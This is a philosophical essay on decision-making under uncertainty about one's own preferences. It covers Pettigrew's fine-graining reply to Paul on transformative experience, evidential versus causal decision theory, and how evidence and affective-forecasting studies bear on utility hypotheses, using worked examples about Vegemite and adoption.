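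### Averaging over utility functions first

In *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, Schulz defends a closely related rule, on which an agent maximises what he calls expected expected value. She takes each utility function she might have, works out an act's expected utility according to that function, and then averages the results, weighting each by her credence that the function is hers. In symbols,

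EEV(A) = sum over all i of P(H_i) × [sum over all S of P(S) × u_i(A & S)]

The bet on toast has an expected utility of ½ × 4 − ½ = 1.5 under the function on which she likes Vegemite, and ½ × (−2) − ½ = −1.5 under the function on which she dislikes it. The weighted average is 1.5q − 1.5(1 − q) = 3q − 1.5, the same as with fine-graining.

The two methods agree here because her tastes, the coin and her decision to bet are independent of one another. Fine-graining uses P(S & H_i || A), while Schulz's rule uses P(S) × P(H_i). These are equal if facts, acts and preferences are independent, but can differ otherwise. In the case of the selective adoption agency, Schulz's rule would use her overall credence of 0.3 in the bad outcome, so applying would be worth −0.096 and she should not apply. Fine-graining accounts for what she would learn about herself by succeeding, which makes applying worth 0.096.

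Schulz knows that his formula leaves out such connections. He suggests that if this causes trouble, one could bring the theory closer to evidential or causal decision theory, which both allow the probability of a state to depend on the act. Pettigrew's version of fine-graining already allows this dependence, so I think it is better to treat Schulz's rule as a convenient special case of it.

The order of averaging might matter for another reason. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) studies agents who are unsure which valuation of their options is correct. In its main example, an agent gives equal credence to two valuations, both of which penalise risk. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. The other option is an even gamble between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and an outcome worth 0 on both. Because of the risk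 penalty, this gamble is worth only 1 on either valuation.

Under Schulz's rule, the agent values each option as a whole on each of the two valuations and then averages the results, so the certain outcome gets 2 and the gamble gets 1. Under fine-graining, she averages over every combination of outcome and valuation, so both options get 2. This removes the penalty for risk, because she never applies either valuation to the gamble as a whole.

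Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the ways of averaging they consider agree if and only if the agent is certain that the value of a gamble is the expected value of its outcomes. Pettigrew's agent accepts expected utility theory, so these methods agree for her. But this assumption limits fine-graining, as it stands, to uncertainty about how much outcomes are worth. Someone who is also unsure how much she minds risk itself can't express that doubt by listing utility functions over outcomes.

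Schulz also mentions a possible argument for averaging, which he leaves for another occasion. By the law of large numbers, an agent who makes many such choices will tend to gain an amount close to the expected expected value. This argument seems reasonable for someone who tries dozens of unfamiliar foods over her life. It is much weaker for someone deciding whether to have a first child, since she makes that choice only once.

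### What the agent can now know and what she assumes

After fine-graining, the agent knows the utility of every finer outcome. For example, she knows that winning the toast is worth 4 if her utility function gives it 4. She still doesn't know the utility of winning the toast itself, because she doesn't know which finer state is true, but she no longer needs to know it because she can calculate with her credences in those states.

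To treat hypotheses about her utility function as states of the world, an agent must assume that one of the utility functions she lists is her own. Pettigrew argues that she can write the list without knowing what any of the experiences would be like, because a utility hypothesis specifies only a number and she knows that utilities are real numbers. That knowledge doesn't determine how much credence she should give each hypothesis, which Pettigrew leaves to the evidence she can collect.

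The numbers must also be comparable with one another. When Pettigrew repeats the adoption example in his 2018 book, he adds that −12, 3 and 10 are on the same scale as the rest of her utilities. This matters because the choice of scale can change the decision. Computer scientists use the same kind of averaging, called "expected expected utility", for programs that must act for users with only partial information about their preferences. Boutilier (2003) points out that the resulting decisions are sensitive to exactly how one represents each utility function.

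In a footnote, Dietrich and Jabarian raise a more general objection to including information about value in the states. In Leonard Savage's classic version of expected utility theory, states describe the facts and a separate utility function describes what the agent values. They argue that if the states also determine utilities, belief and value are no longer independent parts of the theory.

Pettigrew can avoid a formal clash with Savage, because on his account an outcome already includes the state in which it occurs, and different outcomes can have different utilities. But the objection does point to something odd about the method. Suppose one person is almost sure she will love Vegemite and another is almost sure she will hate it. If they use the same hypotheses and the same scale, their tables are identical and they differ only in q. We would normally describe this as a difference in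 what they want, but the method treats it as a difference in what they believe. I think this is the right description if neither has tasted Vegemite and each is predicting her own reaction. It would be a strange way to describe someone who already knows that she loves it.

On the deliberative reading of decision theory, the agent has to reason from her credences, so she must also know roughly what they are. Schulz's argument about preferences that change too slowly to notice seems to apply equally to credences, which can also drift. If she is unsure whether q is 0.49 or 0.51, she can't tell whether the bet on toast is worth taking, though she also has very little to lose by getting it wrong. Larger doubts about her credences would matter more, and she couldn't remove them by splitting the states again, since she would then need credences about her credences. Paul's objection is different.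 She accepts that the agent can expand her set of states and form credences in them, but objects to the kind of evidence on which those credences would have to rest.

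## How supposing an act bears on utility hypotheses

The expected utility formula uses the probability of each finer state on the supposition that the agent performs a given act. This supposition can be subjunctive (what would be the case if she performed the act) or indicative (what is the case given that she does in fact perform it). The conditionals in Pettigrew's 2015 paper are subjunctive. He writes "if I were to perform A, S would be the state of the world" as A > S and calls it a dependency hypothesis.

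Both kinds of supposition usually give the same answer for a coin toss or a driving test, but they can differ when the states also describe the agent's tastes, because her tastes influence how she acts.

### Why the formula uses conditionals

The simplest form of decision theory weights each outcome by p(S), the agent's credence in the state without supposing any act. This goes wrong when the act affects the state. If the learner driver uses the same credence of passing for both acts, not practising has the higher expected utility whatever that credence is, because it has the higher utility whether she passes or fails. At a credence of 0.5, for example, the expected utility is 6 for not practising and 4.5 for practising. This calculation leaves out her reason for practising, which is that it makes her more likely to pass.

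She could instead use the conditional probability p(S given A), which is p(S & A) divided by p(A). This gives the right result for the driver, but it measures how strongly the act indicates the state, whether or not the act influences the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second becomes more likely, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

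Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice where this matters. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted she would take both. Suppose he is right 99% of the time and she values only money. Calculated with conditional probabilities, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

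But her choice can't change what is already in the box. If m is her credence that the million is there, then m is also her credence that it would be there if she took one box, and that it would be there if she took both. If she calculates expected value using these credences in conditionals, taking one box is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, so she should take both.

Robert Stalnaker suggested this use of conditionals in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978 and called the result causal decision theory, as opposed to evidential decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities. Lewis says in *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981) that the evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of the evidential theory reply that people who take one box in Newcomb's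 problem end up richer.

### What makes the credences add up to 1

The weights in an average must add up to 1. Conditional probabilities do so automatically, but credences in conditionals do so only on the extra assumption that, for each act A, the agent is certain that exactly one of the conditionals A > S is true.

This assumption can fail even for the bet on toast. Suppose nobody will toss the coin unless the agent bets. If she doesn't bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. She might then be certain that "if I were to bet, it would land heads" and "if I were to bet, it would land tails" are both false. With a credence of 0 in each, the bet has an expected utility of 0, however much she would like or hate the toast. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns at most $1. The same calculation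 gives this bet an expected utility of 0, so it permits a purchase that is certain to lose at least $99.

Lewis avoids the problem by using conditionals about chances. Even if there is no fact about how the coin would land, there can be a fact about what the chance of heads would be. His dependency hypotheses are also more comprehensive than Pettigrew's, since each describes how everything the agent cares about depends on all her available acts, so exactly one of them is true. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that the coin is fair and 0.2 that it has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Supposing that she bets, her credence in heads is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and her credence in tails is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. These credences add up to 1 because the chances of heads and tails add up to 1 under each hypothesis.

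James Joyce's 1999 version uses a procedure called imaging. As Gallow explains it, the agent starts with her credence in each possible world and moves it to worlds where she performs the act. If the act could have turned out in several ways, she divides the credence among them. Because she only moves credence, the total remains 1. Joyce prefers to read the result subjunctively, as the agent's view of how likely each world would be if she performed the act.

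In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew avoids these details by assuming that the credences obey the probability rules under either kind of supposition. According to *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, a general theory of this kind needs only one other condition, which is that after supposing an act, the agent is certain that she performs it.

The chance version is also useful for hypotheses about utility. Before anyone adopts, there may be no fact about which child the agency would place with her, and so none about how much she would value being that child's parent. There could still be a 0.3 chance that it would be worth −12 to her.

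### When applying is a sign of the agent's taste

Let High be the hypothesis that being a parent would suit the tastes a woman already has, and Low the hypothesis that it wouldn't. Suppose she is sure that applying to adopt wouldn't change those tastes. Then in every possible world where High is true, it would still be true if she applied, and in every world where it is false, it would still be false. The conditional Apply > High is therefore true in exactly the same worlds as High, so

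p(Apply > High) = p(High)

This fits Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence, which the philosopher Kevin Dorst explains. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other.

Indicative supposition doesn't guarantee the same result. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(High given Apply) = p(High) × p(Apply given High) / p(Apply)

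This equals p(High) only if she is no more likely to apply when High is true than when it is false. In *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) describe an agent who supposes something indicatively as revising her opinions as if she had just learned it. When she supposes an act this way, she may therefore change her mind about what led up to it. When she supposes it subjunctively, she keeps its history fixed, including her present tastes.

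Wanting to apply could be a sign of a taste she has never been able to test, because the two could have a common cause. For example, being patient and fond of small children could make her more likely both to apply and to enjoy being a parent.

Suppose that being a parent is worth 10 to her if High is true and −12 if Low is true, that declining to apply is worth 0 either way, and that an application is certain to succeed. Her credences are as follows:

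| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Declines | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence in High starts at 0.5. To suppose indicatively that she applies, she discards the bottom row and rescales the top one, so her credence in High becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. To suppose it subjunctively, she adds each credence in the bottom row to the one above it, because if she in fact declines, she would have had the same tastes had she applied. Both entries in the top row become 0.5, so her credence in High stays the same.

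The evidential expected utility of applying is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−12) = 5.6

and the causal expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1

So she should apply according to evidential decision theory but not according to causal decision theory. Applying breaks even when her credence in High is 12/22, or about 0.55, and the two kinds of supposition put her credence on opposite sides of that figure.

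In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist can argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did. That argument doesn't work here, because applying is better if High is true and worse if Low is true. The causal theorist relies instead on the claim that applying would reveal a taste without producing it. The evidential theorist can reply that among women with this agent's credences who apply, 80% should be glad they did. The causal theorist agrees, but says this is because most of them already had the taste. If the agent doesn't have it, applying because other applicants do well would still leave her with −12.

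The two theories disagree only about evidence that comes from the act itself. If a selective adoption agency accepts her, the evidence comes from the state rather than the act, and both theories take it into account.

The causal answer also depends on how likely she thinks she is to apply. Let a be her credence that she will apply, and suppose that her credence in High remains 0.8 given that she applies and 0.2 given that she declines. Her overall credence in High is 0.2 + 0.6a, and the causal expected utility of applying is 13.2a − 7.6. This is −1 when a is 0.5, as before, but 4.28 when a is 0.9 and −6.28 when a is 0.1. So on the causal theory, she should apply if she becomes fairly sure that she will, and should decline if she becomes fairly sure that she won't. The evidential expected utility of applying is 5.6 in each case. This dependence makes the causal theory awkward as a source of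 advice, but it makes some sense here, since a growing inclination to apply is evidence about her tastes.

### Whether noticing the inclination removes the disagreement

If she can notice that she is inclined to apply, she can take this into account before choosing. Suppose that half of the people in her position feel drawn to being parents, and that all of them apply and nobody else does. High is true of 80% of those who feel drawn and 20% of those who don't, which gives the credences in the table.

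If she notices that she feels drawn, she should raise her credence in High to 0.8 before doing anything. Applying would then tell her nothing more about her tastes, so both theories value it at 5.6. If she notices that she doesn't feel drawn, her credence in High falls to 0.2 and both theories value applying at −7.6. The inclination is said to screen off the act from the taste. Writing T for what she notices, this means that

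p(High given Apply & T) = p(High given T)

This reply is called the tickle defence of evidential decision theory because it assumes that the agent can feel the urge, or "tickle", that would otherwise make her action a sign of something else.

But she may not be able to feel the inclination. Schulz's argument about slowly changing preferences suggests that people can't always tell what they prefer, and the same is probably true of inclinations. Or she may feel drawn to being a parent but be unable to tell how strongly. If only people with a strong inclination send in the form, sending it in would be further evidence that hers is strong. Her credence in High could then be 0.5 after all the introspection she can manage, but 0.8 given that she applies, and the two theories would disagree exactly as before.

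On the deliberative reading of decision theory, an agent's act is less likely to give her evidence about her own tastes. If she knows her credences and utilities and always does what the expected utility calculation recommends, they determine her choice, and she learns nothing more about her tastes by making it. Her act can be additional evidence only if her tastes influence it in some way that bypasses her reasoning. This does seem to happen. Someone may discover how much she wants a child by finding that she has filled in half of an adoption application without ever deciding to apply, though she isn't then choosing by calculating expected utility.

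Pettigrew says in a footnote to his 2017 paper that the difference between the two kinds of supposition "will not matter here", and he makes a similar remark in his 2018 book. This seems right about his reply to Paul, since dividing the states fills the gap in the table whichever way the agent supposes the act. On the tickle defence, the two theories will also usually make the same recommendations to an ideal deliberator who knows her own inclinations. But an actual applicant may be less self-aware, and if she gets 5.6 on one theory and −1 on the other, she has to decide which to follow.

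The choice also affects how she can use Pettigrew's imagined survey of parents. Many parents chose to have children, so their answers may reflect how people who choose parenthood feel about it, which is closer to p(High given Apply) than to p(Apply > High). If she isn't yet drawn to being a parent, the survey could make parenthood look better than it would be for her.

### Acts that change the agent's utilities

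So far we have assumed that applying does not change her tastes. If a utility hypothesis is about what she would value later, the act can help make it true, so p(A > H) can differ from p(H) even on the causal theory.

Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects police work to strengthen that preference. She might have a credence of 0.9 that she would value conformity very highly if she joined the police, but only 0.2 if she became a conservation officer. Her subjunctive credences should differ between the acts because the jobs would affect her values. Her evidential credences could differ even more if people who already love conformity are more likely to join the police.

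For changes that will happen whatever the agent does, such as losing interest in water parks, the formulas in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* use her credence that state S holds and that her overall utility function is U. For changes that her act might bring about, they use her credence in the conditional A > (S & her utility function is U).

With these credences she can say how likely each change is, but she still has to decide which utility function to use. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking about writing a novel. It would meet her current literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and the book would fall short of the new ones. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had done the opposite.

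The weighted sum in Pettigrew's 2015 paper is meant for such cases. It combines local utility functions, each of which measures how much the agent values outcomes at a particular time, into a global utility function, which is the one she uses to decide. Each state describes the world and also specifies her local utility function at every moment of her life. For an outcome in which her local utility functions are lu_1 to lu_n, it is

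u(A & S & my local utility functions are lu_1, …, lu_n) = β_1 × lu_1(A & S) + … + β_n × lu_n(A & S)

The weights β_1 to β_n are zero or greater, and each one determines how much her values at that time count.

Suppose an agent knows that adopting has a local utility of −4 for her now and would have a local utility of 6 once she was a parent. Not adopting is worth 0 at both times. We assume that all these numbers are on one scale. If she gives her present and later values equal weight, adopting has a global utility of

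0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = 1

and she should adopt. If she gives her present values a weight of 0.7 and her later ones 0.3, it has a global utility of

0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1

and she should not. The verdict changes when the weight on her present values passes 0.6. She is certain of every fact in the example, so no change in her credences could explain the difference.

Credences become relevant again if she is unsure whether adopting would change her. Let c be her credence that it would, and suppose that if it didn't, adopting would be worth −4 to her later. With equal weights, adopting has an expected global utility of 5c − 4, so she should adopt if she is more than 80% confident of the change. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected global utility is 3c − 4, which is negative even when c is 1, so she would have no reason to find out how likely the change is.

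The weights could represent credences if there were a fact about which of her utility functions was correct. A weight of 0.3 on her parental values would then mean that she was 30% confident that those values were right. Either way, the weight is not her chance of acquiring them. A fact about which values are correct is most plausible in Pettigrew's immigration case, where the agent thinks her future self will be mistaken. It is much less plausible when one self prefers time with friends and the other prefers time with family, since neither preference seems to be an error. Pettigrew discusses a view of this kind, the "One True Utility Solution", and considers its objectivism implausibly strong.

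### Where the weights could come from

Pettigrew's 2014 model, which predates the local and global one, distinguishes three kinds of value, which partly settles the matter. For what is objectively good, as in the immigration case, the agent counts only her present view. For passing pleasures, such as a day at a water park, she counts how much she will enjoy them at the time. For friendships, careers and other things she values even when they aren't happening, she adds up how much she values them at each time from now on.

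Parenthood seems to belong mainly with friendships and careers. But if every year counts equally, an agent who will have her present values for one more year and parental values for the next 20 gives her present values a weight of 1/21. If adopting a child has a local utility of −4 under her present values and 6 under her parental values, its global utility is about 5.5.

In the comments under the post, Paul described a happily childless woman whose values would reverse if she had a child. Pettigrew replied that his model would make her indifferent if the reversal were exact, for example if she now valued being childless at 1 and having a child at −1, and would swap those values on having a child. But if she would come to value having a child at 2, he said, she should have one. Paul objected that maximising expected utility would then require the woman to "replace" her "current self with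 a new kind of self". Pettigrew thought the recommendation was right, because she would value her life with a child more than she would have valued her life had she stayed childless.

His own example of Deborah makes this harder to accept as a general rule. She wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. Waiting three months would avoid that risk, and she prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that particular child so much that she would not want to have had any other. If her later values get most of the weight, they could support conceiving now. Most people would think she should wait, and that her later gladness doesn't justify creating the risk.

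She could instead choose the weights by asking which values she wants to have. Pettigrew calls preferences about one's own values second-order utilities. Giang, another of his characters, values seriousness and sees no worth in frivolity, but would like to care about frivolity a little more. That gives him some reason to listen to a more light-hearted future self. But Pettigrew points out that second-order utilities can change too, and the agent would then need third-order ones to choose between them. In the case of adoption, her second-order utilities would probably change along with her first-order ones. She now approves of valuing friends above family, but as a parent she would approve of the reverse. If she relies on her present second-order utilities, she is still favouring her present values.

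In a review of Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that Pettigrew's model offers limited practical guidance. In the book, Fernando can bind himself to giving 10% of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, partly because he is psychologically closer to his present self than to his retired self. Burri imagines Fernanda, who prefers portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to spending the money on portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to the morally better values she will have later.

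Burri notes that Pettigrew could add moral considerations to his account, since he doesn't claim that his list of reasonable grounds for weights is complete. But an agent who uses moral considerations makes a further judgment about how much her different selves should count. Evidence can help her with the narrower question of how much she would value being a parent if she became one.

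## Utility hypotheses as empirical hypotheses

Pettigrew claims that once an agent has listed her utility hypotheses, she can answer that narrower question by gathering evidence about them, as she would about any other hypotheses.

It is fairly easy to accept his claim that she can list these hypotheses without knowing what the experience is like. Someone can wonder whether a sealed parcel weighs one, two or three kilograms without knowing what is inside. In the same way, a person who has never tasted Vegemite can wonder whether toast with Vegemite is worth 4 or −2 to her. If the status quo is worth 0 and losing £1 is worth −1, both hypotheses have definite consequences, which she can understand before she tastes it. If the toast is worth 4, a gamble with a 20% chance of winning it and an 80% chance of losing £1 is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 = 0, so she should be indifferent to the gamble. If it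 is worth −2, a 50% chance of having to eat it is as bad as losing £1 for certain.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, support the claim by separating what an experience is like from how much it is worth. Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to salt while her prison guard prefers salt, so the same taste can have a different value for each of them. They add, in an example much like the amputation case, that someone who has never spent a year in isolation in a super-max prison can still tell that it would be bad.

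Since listing the hypotheses gives the agent no credences in them, Pettigrew's reply to Paul depends mostly on his claim about evidence.

### What would make a utility hypothesis true

On the realist reading of decision theory, a fact about the agent's mind makes "toast with Vegemite is worth 4 to me" true or false, a bit like "I am allergic to peanuts". Someone who has never eaten a peanut can have the allergy without knowing it. Allergies in her family are evidence about it, and a doctor can test for it, but if she avoids peanuts all her life she may never find out. Villiger notes that if utilities are real mental states, people may be able to learn about them by introspection or by imagining an outcome. There may be other ways too, just as there is other evidence of an allergy besides feeling ill.

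The comparison works better for Vegemite than for parenthood, because becoming a parent may change her values. Once she is a parent, she can find out roughly how much she values being one, but not whether she was right about her earlier values. If she stays childless, she can't directly check any hypothesis about how much she would value being a parent. The hypotheses are still empirical, though much of her evidence will be indirect. People can have good evidence about things they never observe, such as the temperature at the centre of the sun.

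Hypotheses about an agent's own utilities differ from hypotheses about what is morally valuable. Pettigrew contrasts an agent who is unsure of her own utilities with one who decides by an objective value function that encodes the demands of morality. Suppose a survey finds that 90% of people who try veal enjoy it. This is good evidence that a person who has never eaten veal would enjoy it too, but it hardly bears on whether it is wrong to kill calves for food. On the realist reading, knowing everything about her own psychology would settle every question about her utilities, but she could still ask whether her beliefs about animals were correct.

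Some people will dispute this contrast. Those who think moral truths depend entirely on people's attitudes will say that psychology can settle moral questions too. Others may treat a survey of moral opinions as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, because they think most people are good judges of right and wrong.

An agent can also have both kinds of uncertainty at once. If she wants to do what is in fact right, how much she values eating veal depends partly on whether eating it is wrong. She could split her states again by moral hypothesis, but asking people how much they enjoy veal wouldn't help her assign credences to those hypotheses.

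### Where the evidence comes from

People already rely on evidence about experiences they haven't had. Dougherty and colleagues point out that almost any choice could lead to a new experience. Accepting a first date, for example, might eventually lead to parenthood. If nobody could form reasonable opinions about the value of parenthood before becoming a parent, a childless person couldn't even use decision theory to decide whether to accept the date.

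The most obvious evidence is testimony from people who have had the experience. When they all report that it was good, as in the mystery-box example, their testimony can settle the choice. More often, the reports conflict. Dougherty and colleagues imagine Mary reading that half the people who eat durian, a pungent tropical fruit, quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. They conclude that she should have a credence of 0.5 that she would value eating it.

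She also needs to know how strong the reactions are. If quite liking durian is worth 2 to her and slight nausea is worth −1, eating it has a mean utility of 0.5. If the nausea is worth −3, the mean is −0.5. She can get these numbers from other people's ratings only if she can convert the ratings to her own scale.

People's behaviour is also evidence, and it is especially useful when they have reasons to hide their feelings. Few parents would tell a stranger that they regret having children, but they might reveal their regret by advising friends not to have any. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. A couple who have a second child may love being parents, or may just want company for the first.

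An agent can also look for statistics about people like her. Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample from a population he belongs to, in which 70% assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% assign a low one. With no other evidence, he might have a credence of 0.7 that he would assign it a high utility. But he would abandon that credence if he learned that everyone in the sample had drastically different utilities from his in every other area of life. Similarly, a drug trial is weaker evidence about how the drug would affect a young patient if everyone in the trial was over 80.

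Her own record with new experiences avoids this difficulty because it is about her. Suppose she has tried ten strong-tasting foods for the first time and liked seven of them. If she has no reason to think Vegemite is unusual, she might have a credence of 0.7 that she will like it, which makes the bet on toast worth 0.6. But she may have tried only foods that looked promising, in which case her record overstates her chance of liking a new food. The record is also much shorter for the choices that matter most. By 30, she may have left home, changed careers and moved abroad, and none of these is much like having a child.

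Finally, she may have had experiences that resemble the new one. Cath (2022) argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in grades. A soldier who has been to war has gold knowledge of what war is like, and someone who has only read or heard about it has bronze. An ambulance officer who reads a book about war may recognise something she has felt when treating badly injured people in shock. She then has silver knowledge, because she knows that war feels in some ways like an experience she has had.

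Cath doubts that people need gold knowledge to judge roughly how much an experience is worth. Paul accepts that someone who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye can judge the value of another trip by imagining it. But imagining a holiday is a poor copy of being on one. Even a close friend's face is less detailed in the imagination than in real life, and some people may be unable to form mental images at all. If a poor copy of a familiar experience is good enough for judging its value, then an imperfect model built from similar experiences could be good enough too.

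This is a convincing argument that partial imagination can help, though how much depends on how close the similar experiences are to the new one. Cath grants that they may be too remote when someone lacks a whole sense, or when Mary has seen only black and white. In less extreme cases, imagination may still justify a modest change in credence. For example, an aunt can adjust her credences about parenthood without knowing what being a parent is like. Suppose she finds a weekend with her nephews exhausting and raises her credence that parenthood is worth −12 to her from 0.3 to 0.4. If she keeps her credences in 3 and 10 in the same ratio as before, parenthood's mean utility falls from −0.8 to −2.4.

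### How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings affective forecasts. In a typical study, participants first rate how happy they are. Before an event such as a football game or an HIV diagnosis, one group predicts how happy they will be afterwards. After the event, another group reports how happy they are. Forecasters tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long the event will affect them, an error known as the impact bias. Some of this error may come from the questions, because forecasters may predict how they will feel about the event, while the other group reports how they feel in general.

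Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, used such studies to test Paul's claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine in advance. They reasoned that if she is right, people should be worse at forecasting how happy those experiences will make them. They sorted 84 studies by whether the event was transformative, excluding studies that asked about particular emotions but not happiness.

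They measured the forecasting errors with Hedges's g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They found no systematic difference between the weighted average for transformative events and the average for other events. They also tested whether any difference was small enough to ignore, and the result fell within their bounds of −0.24 and 0.24. If answers on a nine-point happiness scale have a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations is about half a point.

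This is evidence against the claim that novelty makes forecasts worse, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are good, since people were inaccurate about both kinds of event. The test also depends on using happiness to measure the value of an experience. Mathony and Messerli acknowledge that Paul thinks an experience can be valuable for what it reveals even if it makes a person less happy. Cath adds that Paul could deny that imagining an experience and predicting one's happiness are as closely linked as the test requires.

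Even so, the finding matters for the bet on toast. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that she would like Vegemite, so the bet is worth 0.3. If she has doubled the size of every gain and loss, correcting the error halves the bet's value to 0.15, and she should still take it. But if she has exaggerated only the unfamiliar outcome, so that the toast is really worth 2 or −1 while losing £1 is still worth −1, the bet is worth −0.1 and she should refuse it. Exaggeration is therefore most dangerous when it affects new experiences more than familiar ones. The meta-analysis found no sign of this on average, but that is only rough evidence that people exaggerate both by the same factor, because errors that are equal in standard deviations needn't be equal in proportion.

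Individual errors can also be large when the average error is small. If half of the forecasters expect too much from parenthood and half expect too little, the average error could be close to zero even though every forecast is wrong. A study that compares one group's forecasts with another group's experiences can't show how far off any one forecast was. So an agent who relies on her imagination should give some credence to utilities well above and below the one she imagines.

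### Combining uncertain reference classes

An agent who uses statistics also has to decide which people to compare herself with. In the adoption example, Pettigrew adds that he enjoys spending time with his nieces and nephew and is moderately anxious. He supposes that people who enjoy being around children value parenthood much as other parents do, but that moderately anxious people don't. He doesn't know the figures for moderately anxious people, so he should form credences about what those figures might be and combine these with what he knows about parents in general.

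Pettigrew doesn't give a numerical example of this step, so suppose an anxious woman thinks only two distributions are possible for people like her, one pessimistic and one optimistic, and gives each a credence of 0.5.

| | Worth 10 | Worth 3 | Worth −12 | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5% | 45% | 50% | −4.15 |
| Optimistic | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Her credences | 7.5% | 57.5% | 35% | −1.725 |

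The means of the two distributions are

0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.5 × (−12) = −4.15

0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × (−12) = 0.7

Her credence in each utility is the average of the two percentages above it in the table. The mean utility of being a parent is therefore the average of the two means:

0.5 × (−4.15) + 0.5 × 0.7 = −1.725

If an application is certain to succeed and not applying is worth 0, she should not apply. More generally, if her credence in the pessimistic distribution is w, being a parent has a mean utility of 0.7 − 4.85w, so she should apply only if w is below about 0.14. Adopting is only slightly better than not adopting under the optimistic distribution, so a fairly small chance that the pessimistic one is correct is enough to make applying the worse choice.

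She can get evidence about w by asking randomly chosen anxious parents whether they are glad to be parents. Suppose that those who value being a parent at 3 or 10 are glad and that everyone answers honestly. Then 50% would say yes on the pessimistic distribution and 80% on the optimistic one. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the pessimistic distribution by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Four yeses in a row reduce the odds from 1 to about 0.15, so w falls to about 0.13. Being a parent then has a mean utility of about 0.06, so she should apply. A no multiplies the odds by 2.5, which cancels out about two yeses.

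She can also allow for parents who hide their regrets. If half of the parents who aren't glad say they are, 75% would say yes on the pessimistic distribution and 90% on the optimistic one. Each yes is now weaker evidence, and she would need ten in a row to make applying worthwhile.

These calculations support Pettigrew's claim that evidence bears on utility hypotheses in the usual way, though Sarah Moss objects that credences like these may not amount to knowledge. They also show that the agent needs starting credences in the two distributions and some reason to ignore all the others.

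### The value of finding out

Gathering evidence takes time, so she may also want to know whether it is worthwhile. I. J. Good partly answered this in the 1960s by proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will use it to maximise expected utility. Whatever she learns, she can still choose the act she would have chosen anyway, and sometimes she will find a better one.

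More precisely, suppose she will learn exactly one of the propositions E_1 to E_n before choosing. Then

sum over all j of P(E_j) × [highest EU of any act, given E_j] ≥ highest EU of any act now

On the right, she has to choose a single act for all cases, and its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each thing she might learn. On the left, she can choose the best act for each case, so she can't do worse. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever she learns. London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the guarantee can fail if the agent's acts affect the probabilities of the states.

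In the bet on toast, a free taste was worth 0.75 to an agent with a credence of 0.5 that she would like Vegemite. Now suppose her credence, q, is 0.4. Without the taste, the bet is worth 3 × 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.3, so she refuses it and gets 0. With the taste, she will bet only if she likes it, in which case the bet is worth 1.5. The taste is therefore worth

0.4 × 1.5 − 0 = 0.6

It is worth 1.5q if q is at most 0.5 and 1.5(1 − q) if q is higher, so it is worth most when q is 0.5 and nothing when she is already certain.

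Less reliable evidence is worth less. Suppose she can't taste Vegemite herself but can ask a friend who shares 80% of her likes and 80% of her dislikes in food. The probability that he likes Vegemite is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If he does, her credence that she would like it rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and the bet is worth about 0.68. Otherwise she refuses the bet, so asking him is worth 0.44 × 0.68, or about 0.3. If he shared only 60% of her likes and 60% of her dislikes, hearing that he likes Vegemite would raise her credence to just 0.5, where the bet breaks even. His answer couldn't improve her choice, so it would be worth nothing to her.

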